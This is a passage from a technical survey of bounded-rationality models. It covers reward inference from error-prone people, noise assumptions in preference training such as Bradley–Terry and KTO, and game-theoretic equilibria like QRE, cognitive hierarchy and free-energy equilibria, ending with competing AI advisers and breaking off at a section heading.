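The three cars from the previous section, worth 10, 8 and 0, show how this can happen. A shopper who never errs always buys the first car. She would do the same if the second were worth 1, so her purchases don't show how much less it is worth than the first. At β = 0.5 she buys the second car 27% of the time and the third almost never, and an observer who knows β can work out that the second is nearly as good as the first. Chan and colleagues give a similar example with myopia. A short-sighted person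 may act differently under two rewards that would lead a far-sighted person to act the same way. They prove that some irrationalities are arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour.

They find this encouraging, since it is probably easier to learn how people err than to stop them from erring. But the benefit depends on the robot knowing the correct model, which is the knowledge the impossibility theorem concerns. Schwarzer and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that wrong models can lead to dramatically wrong rewards.

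### Better models of the person

Standard models treat a person's mistakes as random noise that has the same strength for every decision. One alternative is to model what causes the mistakes. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that a person reasons step by step and stops early. A chess player, for instance, searches through possible moves until her budget runs out. The method infers the budget and the goal together, so it can represent someone who makes the same short-sighted mistake every time, like the buyer who considers only a car's first month.

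They tested it on three tasks: inferring destinations from routes, inferring what people meant from their utterances, and predicting the next move in human chess games. It matched or beat Boltzmann models on all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill, partners' skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they capture something real about how much people think. However, everyone already knows that chess players want to win, so predicting their moves well doesn't show that the method would find a goal nobody knew.

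The approach's normative assumption is its model of how a person reasons. The model assumes that she reasons towards her goal but may stop too soon, which rules out the possibility that she is anti-rational and has the opposite goal.

People also change while an assistant watches them. Someone new to streaming may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, falls towards zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the softmax rule, using estimates that approach the true values.

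An observer can find a no-regret learner's best option by always guessing that it is her latest choice. The total loss from acting on these guesses is at most one unit more than the learner's own. In general, the observer can't recover anything else. A learner who always watches thrillers may like nothing else or may like everything equally, and both fit the definition of no-regret learning. With a Boltzmann learner, the observer can estimate the rewards of all the options from how often the learner chooses each one. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero, but more slowly when the learner rarely picks some options.

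So a learner who settles on the best option hides the rest of her preferences, for the same reason that the faultless car buyer does. These results are proved but not tested in experiments. The positive result also requires the observer to know β and the learner to end up with correct values. The paper concedes that the second requirement doesn't fit people with bounded rationality, who may never estimate their own rewards correctly.

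### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the person or why their behaviour falls short. The training data record how people or robots behave in a collection of tasks where the reward is already known. In a new task, the network sees only behaviour. They prove that, with enough data and under standard technical conditions, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate that the behaviour allows.

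The known rewards replace the normative assumption. A network trained on anti-rational people whose rewards are on record would learn to infer that such people want the opposite of what they pursue. One of the experiments comes close to this. In a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, some demonstrators reached for a point displaced from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image. The method handled these errors well because each wrong movement still corresponded to one goal. It did less well when demonstrators moved at random so often that the goal was hard to identify.

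Each robot's score was the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it closed after training. In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The robot scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward and zero or less for three methods that imitate the demonstrator. In another test, demonstrators circled around a wrong position. The robot scored 0.93 when it only had to reach the goal, compared with 0.96 for a robot trained on the true reward.

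These results used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 reward-labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states, the score for reaching fell to 0.50, and the score for picking and placing was 0.02. Some of the failures resemble ones seen in language-model training. In regions the labelled states did not cover, the inferred reward sometimes had a false peak, and the robot moved toward it.

All the demonstrators were scripts, and the labels would be hard to get for real people. An experimenter can pay volunteers to pursue a stated goal so that the reward is known, but the method assumes that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. A volunteer shopping for an imaginary car may make different mistakes from a tired person spending their own money. Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimated rewards to future work.

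### Asking questions a person can answer

Besides watching the user, an assistant can choose what to ask and tell the user where to look. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried this with a robot in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Existing methods can detect which features, such as distance from people, she neglected. A robot that treats all her demonstrations as equally careful will conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee near people, and will waste its first questions correcting that error.

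Their robot discards what the demonstrations implied about features the person neglected and keeps the rest. It then shows her pairs of movements that differ in a neglected feature and tells her which feature to attend to. In effect, each feature gets its own β, which is zero if she ignores that feature. In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence raised the reward the robot achieved by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

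Twelve people then took part in a study with a simulated coffee task. Each answered ten questions about each of two neglected features, under all four combinations of old or new method, with or without the explanation. Both the new method and the explanation significantly improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer. The experimenters gave the robot the true list of neglected features, but in real use it would have to detect them and would sometimes be wrong. They also told the participants what to want (an upright mug, close to the table, away from the laptop and the person), so the study tested whether people can convey a goal they have been given.

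Narrow questions don't reveal how much the named feature matters relative to the others. One participant was unsure how to weigh it, and the simulations showed the same problem. When only one feature had been neglected, the robot with explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about that feature's relative weight.

The problem is different when an assistant proposes finished work. A programmer may reject a complete rewrite of her code because it is bad, or because she can't face checking it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, start from the softmax rule with a default that leans towards rejection, more strongly for larger changes. This gives

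P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Here ΔV is how much the proposal improves matters by the user's own standards, and d is its distance from the current state. The function g converts distance into effort, ρ is how much that effort puts her off, and κ plays the part of β. The user is as likely to accept as to reject when the improvement exactly pays for the effort of checking.

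To learn ρ, an assistant should sometimes go beyond this point. Suppose ΔV equals d, the effort is d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The user then accepts half of all proposals at distance 2, but the most informative proposals are at a distance of about 3, where she accepts only 17%. Tiny changes reveal little because she will hardly notice the effort, and huge ones because she will refuse them anyway. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one she will probably reject.

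A new planner infers the user's limits, looks two proposals ahead and takes account of what it would learn from each reply. In one simulated task, the assistant had five proposals to bring a user to her preferred end of a branching path. When proposals were hard to check, the new planner succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a planner that inferred the user's limits but considered only the next reply, and 99% for one that was given the user's parameters. When proposals were easier to check, the new planner had no advantage. In a second task, taking account of what it would learn raised the success rate from 55.5% to 81.5% between planners that looked equally far ahead.

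All the users were simulated and followed the same formula that the planner assumed, so the experiments show what an assistant could gain if the formula were right. They don't test whether real people reject code in proportion to the square of its distance from what they had. According to the paper, the best measure of distance is likely to depend on the task.

### Preference training and the noise model

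The most widespread form of reward inference is the first stage of training language models on human feedback, the fitting of a reward model to people's choices between two replies. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, notes that the standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the softmax rule for two options with a uniform default, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward r. DPO, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, makes the same assumption. Under this assumption, an even split between two replies always means that they are about equally good.

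Labellers may split evenly because two replies are close in quality, or because they missed a difference between them. For example, a fluent reply may contain an error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". In his model, taken from the economics of rational inattention, each comparison has its own β, which is low when the difference is hidden. Labellers may also favour one reply by default, for instance because of its format.

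Uneven attention can lead a Bradley–Terry model to misrank replies even when the majority of labellers prefer the better reply in each pair. Suppose three replies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. When all pairs are equally common, the model ranks replies by the share of comparisons they win. B wins 64% and A only 60%, so the model puts B first.

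More labels wouldn't separate attention from value, because choices depend only on the product of the two. Low attention also makes each label less informative. If attention (β) halves, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two replies is better roughly quadruples.

Xing looked for this effect in real people's votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. He analysed 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. The share of the data that broke this rule was 4.2%. Chance alone would give 2.5% on average, and would produce a gap that large only 0.8% of the time. This is decent evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but weaker evidence for the attention model, because pooling votes from many users and questions can also produce cycles. The misfit was also small,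 and it was no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half a win each.

A second set of data came from 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task for which the experimenters knew the right answers. The participants' sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six, so a single β for all labellers is a poor assumption even for a simple task. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore contained information about the size of the difference that the choices did not. Xing suggests that companies record response times when they collect feedback, which would be cheap. Nobody has yet shown that this improves a reward model for language. A labeller who overlooks an error may answer quickly and confidently, so developers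 would also have to learn how to interpret the times.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption with an account of human judgment drawn from prospect theory. In that theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, gives current wealth as an example of a reference point. KTO also requires less from labellers, who only have to mark single replies as good or bad, not compare pairs.

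For each reply, developers compute r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply is under the model being trained than under the original model. The reference point z is the average KL divergence of the model being trained from the original. A good reply has the value λσ(β(r − z)) and a bad one λσ(β(z − r)), where β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the average of these values. The weight λ can differ between good and bad replies, so developers can make losses count for more.

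With β = 1, raising r − z for a good reply from 1.5 to 2.5 adds 0.11 to its value, while raising it from 4.5 to 5.5 adds only 0.007. So training soon stops pushing replies that are already well above the reference point. It also barely changes replies far on the wrong side, which may be sensible if many of them are mislabeled. The paper on image generators describes KTO as resilient to such noise. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses a KTO-style loss to make reasoning models more factual, adds that KTO tolerates very unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

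In the original experiments, KTO did as well as or better than methods that use pairs of replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that successful training objectives work partly because they reflect human biases, but they also found that no single objective is best everywhere. Their results are good evidence that KTO is practical, but weaker evidence that labellers judge replies as prospect theory describes, since the same curve also limits the damage from bad labels.

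KTO also has a different aim from the other methods here. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to separate people's wants from their biases, whereas KTO builds a fixed set of biases into the objective and maximises value as people perceive it. If a labeller marks a fluent reply as good because she missed its error, KTO makes that reply more likely, as DPO would if she had preferred it to a correct one.

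## Games among agents that make mistakes

In the car sale, we assumed that the seller's assistant leaves out a fault one time in five, and at that rate the buyer's assistant should pay for an inspection. If the seller's assistant follows the softmax rule, it leaves out faults more often when doing so lowers its payoff less, and the size of that loss depends on how often buyers inspect. Buyers inspect more when sellers leave out more faults, so we have to work out both assistants' error rates together to predict either one.

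### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a way to do this in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses better options more often but not always, and judges its options by what the others really do, mistakes included. In the usual logit version, player i takes action a with probability

πᵢ(a) = exp(βuᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(βuᵢ(b))

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected utility of a against the other players' actual probabilities, and the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The formula applies the single-agent rule, with a uniform default, to all players at once.

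Let x be the chance that the buyer's assistant buys at once and y the chance that the seller's assistant lists the faults. Buying at once beats inspecting by 1 if the seller's assistant lists the faults and is worse by 8 if it doesn't, an average advantage of 9y − 8. Listing the faults is better for the seller by 1 if the buyer buys at once and by 2 if the buyer inspects, an average of 2 − x. So

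x = σ(β(9y − 8)) and y = σ(β(2 − x))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), as before.

| β | Buyer buys at once | Seller leaves out faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6% |
| → ∞ | 100% | 0% |

At β = 1, the seller's error rate is above the break-even point of one in nine, so the buyer usually inspects. The bottom row shows the Nash equilibrium, which poorly predicts the behavior of assistants with a β of 1 or 2.

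The two theories also differ on how a player's own payoffs affect its behaviour. Suppose a dishonest seller hides a fault in either the engine or the bodywork, and the buyer has time to check only one. Finding an engine fault is worth 4 to the buyer and finding a bodywork fault is worth 1. The seller gets 1 if the buyer misses the fault. At the Nash equilibrium, the buyer checks each place half the time, since any other mix would make one hiding place safer for the seller. If finding an engine fault were worth 40, the buyer would still check the engine half the time, and only the seller's behaviour would change. In the QRE at β = 1, the buyer checks the engine 72% of the time, and would check it more often if finding an engine fault were worth more.

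### Limited steps of reasoning

The title of *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) names two assumptions behind Nash equilibrium. Best response means that players choose the best option given what they expect of each other, and mutual consistency means that those expectations are correct. QRE drops best response but keeps mutual consistency, so players make noisy choices while their expectations of each other are exactly right.

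In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the others and usually acts at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose a large crowd plays a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50, so level-1 players say 33 and level-2 players say 22. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone says 0.

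The cognitive hierarchy model replaces the odd assumption that a level-2 player believes everyone else is at exactly level 1. Players in this model expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The usual version assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter τ is the average number of reasoning steps. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the other players to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27.

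Deeper reasoning can leave a group worse off. In a centipede game, two players alternate, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Suppose the shares are 4 and 1 on the first turn, 8 and 2 on the second, 16 and 4 on the third, and 32 and 8 on the fourth. If nobody takes, the first player gets 64 and the second 16. A level-0 player takes or passes with equal probability. Two level-1 players pass until the fourth turn and earn 40 between them. Two level-2 players stop a turn earlier and earn 20, two level-3 players earn 10, and two level-4 players take at once, as at the Nash equilibrium, and earn 5. Kulveit asks whether an equilibrium survives when the agents get smarter. In this game the level-1 outcome does not, and each extra step of reasoning from level 1 to level 4 halves what the pair earns.

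### Which model predicts people best

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and two hybrid models on ten published data sets of people playing two-player games. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored it on the rest, so a flexible model could not score better by fitting noise.

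Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices less accurately than the behavioural models did. The best of the existing models was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994. Its players reason for up to two steps and also make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. Its success suggests that noise and shallow reasoning are separate weaknesses, and that a model with only one of them leaves out part of how people play.

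As with reward inference, however, good predictions did not make the model's parameters meaningful. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the best-fitting values conflicted with the parameters' intended economic interpretation. They then built a simpler two-parameter model that combines the cognitive hierarchy with softmax errors, and it predicted better than all the others.

The original cognitive hierarchy model shows how a fitted parameter can fail to measure what it was meant to. Its inventors recommended a value of 1.5 for τ, the average level of reasoning, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it at between 0.51 and 0.59. At 0.55, 58% of people would be level-0 players, who choose at random, which seems too many. Higher-level players in this model never make mistakes, so the 58% may partly reflect errors by people who did think.

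Uniformly random play is also a crude model of someone who doesn't reason about others, because such a person may still notice that one option has a large payoff. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) replaces it with richer descriptions, and *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) evaluates both kinds. All ten data sets in the earlier comparison recorded first attempts at a game, so they provide little evidence about traders or software that meet the same situation thousands of times.

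### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither hunter randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In a third, each hunts stag with probability 0.75.

If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p on average and hare is worth 3. When both hunters have the same β and behave alike, a QRE must satisfy

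p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(4p − 3)))

At β = 1 the only solution is for each hunter to hunt stag about 6% of the time. Both would prefer to hunt stag together and both know it, but each makes too many mistakes for the other to rely on. At β = 4 there are three solutions: almost 0%, 87% and 97%. If the hunters repeatedly adjust to each other, they move to 97% when they start above 87% and end up hunting hare when they start below it.

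The cooperative solution first appears at a β of about 3.59, where p is already 92%. A small increase in precision can therefore make a new outcome possible, even if nobody's preferences change. The increase doesn't guarantee that outcome, because hunting hare remains an equilibrium at every higher β.

Making only one hunter more precise helps only if the other is reliable enough. Suppose one is perfectly rational and the other has a β of 2. In one equilibrium, the rational hunter always hunts stag and the other does so 88% of the time, although two hunters with a β of 2 could not cooperate at all. But if the less precise hunter's β is below ln 3 ≈ 1.10, she hunts stag less than 75% of the time even when she is certain that her partner will hunt stag, so the rational hunter is better off hunting hare.

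Quadrupling all the payoffs has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 4. Economists usually treat utilities that differ only in scale as equivalent, so Wright and Leyton-Brown see this dependence on scale as a problem, though they accept that it makes sense if people play differently for higher stakes.

They also follow a common convention for choosing among several QREs, which is to start from random play at β = 0 and track the solution as β rises. In games like this one, that path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Here that is hare, because wrongly hunting stag loses 3 and wrongly hunting hare loses only 1. A researcher who follows the convention would predict hare at every β and miss the cooperative solution.

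Engineers who train several AI systems together want to avoid multiple equilibria, and they want predictions that don't jump when estimated payoffs are slightly wrong. A perfectly rational car buyer buys at once if she expects 10% of sellers to leave out faults, but inspects if she expects 12%. For a buyer with β = 2, the same change only lowers the chance of buying at once from 55% to 46%. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of QRE whose players are also averse to risk. The paper proves that this version's policies change smoothly with the estimated payoffs, unlike Nash equilibria. In coordination tests, agents trained this way did about as well as other agents when paired with their training partners. With unfamiliar partners, they did much better than agents trained to play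 Nash equilibria.

Risk aversion may make play more stable but reduce cooperation. In the stag hunt, a risk-averse hunter acts as if her partner were less reliable than he is. With the standard risk measure that Gonzales and colleagues describe, set to a risk aversion of 1, the cooperative solution at β = 4 disappears, leaving a single, stable solution in which almost nobody hunts stag.

### Free-energy equilibria

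The stag hunt lasts one move, and both hunters know its rules. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a 2024 paper by David Hyland, Gavenčiak, Kulveit and others, covers longer interactions among agents that see only part of their surroundings and may differ in rationality. Hyland gives the details in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Each agent has a world model Qᵢ, which assigns probabilities to every course that events could take, including what the other agents will do. It also has a utility Uᵢ for each course of events, a habitual policy πᵢ⁰ and its own βᵢ. It chooses the policy πᵢ that minimises, up to a constant,

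Gᵢ = KL(Qᵢ(πᵢ) ‖ Qᵢ(πᵢ⁰)) − βᵢE[Uᵢ]

The KL term compares the future the agent expects under its new policy with the one it expects under its habits. Dividing G by −βᵢ gives the free energy of the single-agent model, which the agent maximises. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can lower its G by changing only its own policy.

Hyland proves that in a one-move game this is a QRE in which each player has a default. *A Predictive Theory of Games* also connects QRE to free energy in statistical physics. The default can greatly change the outcome. If both hunters hunt stag 90% of the time by default and β stays at 1, they hunt stag 95% of the time in the only equilibrium, compared with 6% under a uniform default. So agents that often make mistakes can still cooperate if their defaults favor cooperation. For language models, those defaults would come from training.

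Free-energy equilibria approach Nash equilibria as every β grows without limit, provided the agents act independently. If the agents can coordinate through a shared signal, the limit is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that no agent would gain by leaving before it starts. Hyland shows that an equilibrium exists in every one-move game, but whether one exists in longer games with hidden information remains open.

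The framework allows agents to have mistaken world models. For example, a hunter with a β of 4 who wrongly thinks that her partner hunts stag 70% of the time will hunt stag only 31% of the time, even if the partner always does. But the theorems that connect free-energy equilibria to older concepts assume that every agent knows the game and the other agents' policies. They also assume fixed beliefs, so they don't cover agents that learn about each other as they play. The theorems are therefore of little use for studying mistaken agents, the case that matters most for people dealing with unfamiliar AI systems.

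*Free-Energy Equilibria* also proposes studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with the policies that minimise the agents' free energy jointly. The stag hunt shows how such a comparison could work. At β = 1, each hunter's utility minus information cost is 2.37 at equilibrium. If they chose their policies together, they would hunt stag 99% of the time and get 3.31 each, which is 0.95 more than when they choose separately. At β = 4, the joint optimum is 3.83, and the cooperative equilibrium is 0.10 below it while the hare equilibrium is 1.00 below. The gap therefore measures how well a group does in a particular equilibrium, and it can be small or large for the same two agents.

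The measure is harder to define when agents differ in rationality. Each agent's utility in G is multiplied by its own β, so adding up the Gs would give more weight to the more rational agents. Dividing each G by its agent's β before adding avoids this, but someone must still decide how to compare one agent's utility with another's.

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a group may settle into a free-energy equilibrium in which a few agents control the others to their detriment. It calls for research on what makes some equilibria better for society and how incentives could steer people towards them. Hyland asks what goes wrong when someone designs incentives for perfectly rational agents but the real agents are not perfectly rational. Suppose a fine lowers the value of hare from 3 to 2. Two hunters with a β of 1 will then hunt stag 50% of the time, up from 6%. Two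 hunters with a β of 4 who are used to hunting hare will hardly react, because each still expects the other to hunt hare. They would need a reason to expect each other to change.

### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

In both QRE and the independent form of free-energy equilibrium, each player randomises separately. Real players may instead coordinate through something they can all see, as drivers do at a traffic light. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974) describes this with an imaginary mediator who randomly draws a combination of actions, one for each player, and privately tells each player their own action. The probabilities the mediator uses form an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying when the others obey.

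Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax this condition. Let ρ(a, c) be the probability that the mediator tells player i to take action a and the others to take c. For every alternative action a′, they require

Σ ρ(a, c) [uᵢ(a′, c) − uᵢ(a, c)] ≤ γᵢ(a)

where the sum runs over c. The left side is the average gain from taking a′ whenever the mediator recommends a, weighted by how often that happens. The slack γᵢ(a) is the largest gain that the model lets the player pass up. Many distributions usually satisfy the condition, so Zhao and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. They prove that this gives exactly one prediction for any set of slacks. With large enough slacks, all combinations are equally likely.

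In the stag hunt with no slack, both players hunt stag 43% of the time, both hunt hare 28% of the time, and each of the two mismatches happens 14% of the time. Unlike QRE, the theory always gives a single solution. It does so because the entropy rule picks the most spread-out plan, but nothing in the hunters' behaviour explains why they would follow that plan.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the theory on twelve games with two options per player, which people had played in an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura. They used KL divergence to measure how far each theory's best fit was from the observed play. The average was 0.0040 for correlated QRE, 57% lower than the 0.0093 for ordinary QRE. Correlated QRE fitted better in nine games, but the difference was statistically clear in only four, and ordinary QRE was clearly better in one game.

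Much of this advantage comes from extra free parameters. In these games correlated QRE has four slacks, one for each player and action, while ordinary QRE has only β. Each game has four possible outcomes, so there are only three independent frequencies to explain. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a version with a single slack. Its average divergence was 0.0072, so about 40% of the improvement remains when both theories have one parameter. The single-slack version fit better than ordinary QRE in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. All these figures measure fit to the data used to set the parameters. Nobody has yet tested the theory on unseen games, the way Wright and Leyton-Brown tested the older models.

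For the same twelve games, Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models. The main text describes them as GPT-5.x models, but the appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with its "mini" version. When they paired the models with each other, correlated QRE's average divergence was 0.235 and ordinary QRE's was 0.243, a difference of 3%. Both divergences are far higher than those for people, so neither theory describes these models' play well.

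Correlated QRE's 3% advantage also depends on a single game. Ordinary QRE had the lower average divergence in seven of the twelve games, and it would have done better overall without the game where correlated QRE did best. Correlated QRE's extra parameters are a more likely explanation for its advantage than correlation between the players. The models had no way to coordinate, because each answered a separate request with no history, shared signal or information about which model it faced.

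Ordinary QRE fitted the human–AI games better, with an average divergence of 0.089 compared with 0.100. However, no person played against a model in these games. Zhao and colleagues built them by multiplying how often people made each choice in the old experiment by how often the models made each choice. This makes the two sides' choices independent, as ordinary QRE assumes, so we can't tell from this comparison which theory would describe people and AI systems that actually respond to each other.

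The remaining tests used games with more actions or players. In seven two-player games with three to seven actions each, correlated QRE did better in 111 of 147 pairings of models, and ordinary QRE did better in 24. However, the fits reported for ordinary QRE in two of these games can't be its best. Their average divergences are 10.6 and 7.4, but ordinary QRE with β = 0 is random play, whose divergence can't exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in the first game or ln 25 ≈ 3.2 in the second. In the other five games, correlated QRE did better in 75 of 105 pairings, using ten or fourteen slacks where ordinary QRE uses only β.

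Correlated QRE failed on pairs from the GPT-5 family in the three-action game, where they chose the Nash equilibrium 98–99% of the time. Ordinary QRE can approach such play by raising β, whereas the entropy rule keeps correlated QRE more spread out. In a three-player game, correlated QRE fitted better than ordinary QRE for all 56 combinations of models, with an average divergence 22% lower. It had nine slacks in that game, and the models again received no shared signal.

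## One person relying on several imperfect AI systems

In the games so far, each player's action directly affected the others' payoffs. When a person asks several AI systems for advice, only she acts, and the systems affect the result only through their advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether she can do as well with several advisers that each have different aims as with one whose aims fully match hers.

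They find that she can, and the main condition is that her utility be close to a weighted mix of the advisers' utilities. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatments but also favours its maker's drugs. Since each drug has only one maker, these biases cancel out in the average, provided all the relevant companies take part.

### Two advisers and four cars

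Suppose the woman looking for a car gives equal weight to low cost and high quality but can't judge cars herself. One adviser cares only about cost and the other only about quality. The table gives invented scores out of 10, with cheaper cars scoring higher on cost.

| Car | Cheapness | Quality | Privacy | Her utility, ignoring privacy | Her utility, including privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
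| Saloon | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Luxury car | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Old estate car | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.7 |

If she doesn't care about privacy, her utility is exactly the average of the two advisers' utilities. Suppose she tries both advisers and then follows the one whose advice gives her the higher utility. At first the cost adviser recommends the hatchback and the quality adviser recommends the luxury car. Both are worth 4 to her, and she happens to pick the cost adviser. This gives the quality adviser 0, so it does better to recommend the saloon, because she then follows its advice and it gets 7. No car is worth more to her than the saloon, so the cost adviser can't get her to switch back.

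An outcome that gives her less than 7 cannot last. The advisers' utilities would then add up to less than 14, so at least one adviser would get less than 7. That adviser would gain by recommending the saloon, and she would follow that recommendation.

If she also wants a car that doesn't report her movements to the manufacturer, and weights all three goals equally, the old estate car becomes her best choice. But each adviser gets 7 from the saloon and only 5 from the estate car, so both keep recommending the saloon and she gets 4.7. A third adviser that cared only about privacy would get 0 from the saloon and 10 from the estate car, so it would recommend the estate car and persuade her to choose it.

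### The general guarantee

In the full model, the best action depends on a state of the world that the user can't observe. She has some information about it, as do the advisers, and everyone knows the correct prior probabilities. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI system replies to anything the user might write. This represents deploying a model with fixed weights. The user learns the rules, talks privately with each adviser for a set number of rounds, and then acts. The providers care only about her action and the state, and their rules form a Nash equilibrium.

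Let u be the user's utility and Uᵢ that of adviser i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ adding up to at most one, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε. In the privacy example, the best mix of the two original advisers differs from her utility by up to 1.7 points out of 10, so ε is 1.7. The theorem therefore guarantees her only 3.3, but she gets 4.7.

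The proof generalises the argument about the saloon. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching alone to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use, so the weighted sum of the advisers' gains from switching is zero or less. The user's gain is within 2ε of that sum, so it is at most 2ε.

Adding up the gains works only if she ends up with the same result whichever adviser switches. This is true if one aligned adviser could tell her the best action, because she would then take that action whoever recommended it. It is also true if she tests all the advisers and uses only the best, as a company might before signing with one provider. In that version, the theorem needs no assumption about how much an aligned adviser could teach her.

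The advisers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor prefers convictions, the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look innocent, the largest share for which the judge will still acquit those who look innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone, whereas full information would give 2. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because a prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's strategy could, for example, double their own utility from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing everything. The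 theorem guarantees the judge the full 2 in any equilibrium.

### A user who makes mistakes

In a second version of the model, the user is boundedly rational. In each round she honestly reports how good she thinks each option is, and at the end she chooses by quantal response, the softmax rule with a uniform default. With n options, she loses at most ln(n)/β on average compared with always taking the option that looks best. For the three cars worth 10, 8 and 0, with β = 0.5, this bound is 2.2 and the average loss is 0.58.

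Her noisy choices also help because, as with the car buyer in the previous section, small changes in her estimates barely change what she chooses. It therefore hardly matters which adviser informed her, and the proof still works approximately. A fully rational user might commit to choosing this way for that reason. However, a high β makes her sensitive to small differences again. If there are four options and an aligned adviser could bring her estimates to within 0.001 of the truth, the guarantee is strongest at a β of about 18, where it is still 0.15 below the ideal even with ε at zero.

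Collina and colleagues work out how long the conversation must be if a person and an aligned adviser exchange only estimates. Their formula combines several worst-case bounds. With two options and ε = 0, it gives her no guarantee until the conversation exceeds about 10¹⁶ rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

### Testing the condition and the game

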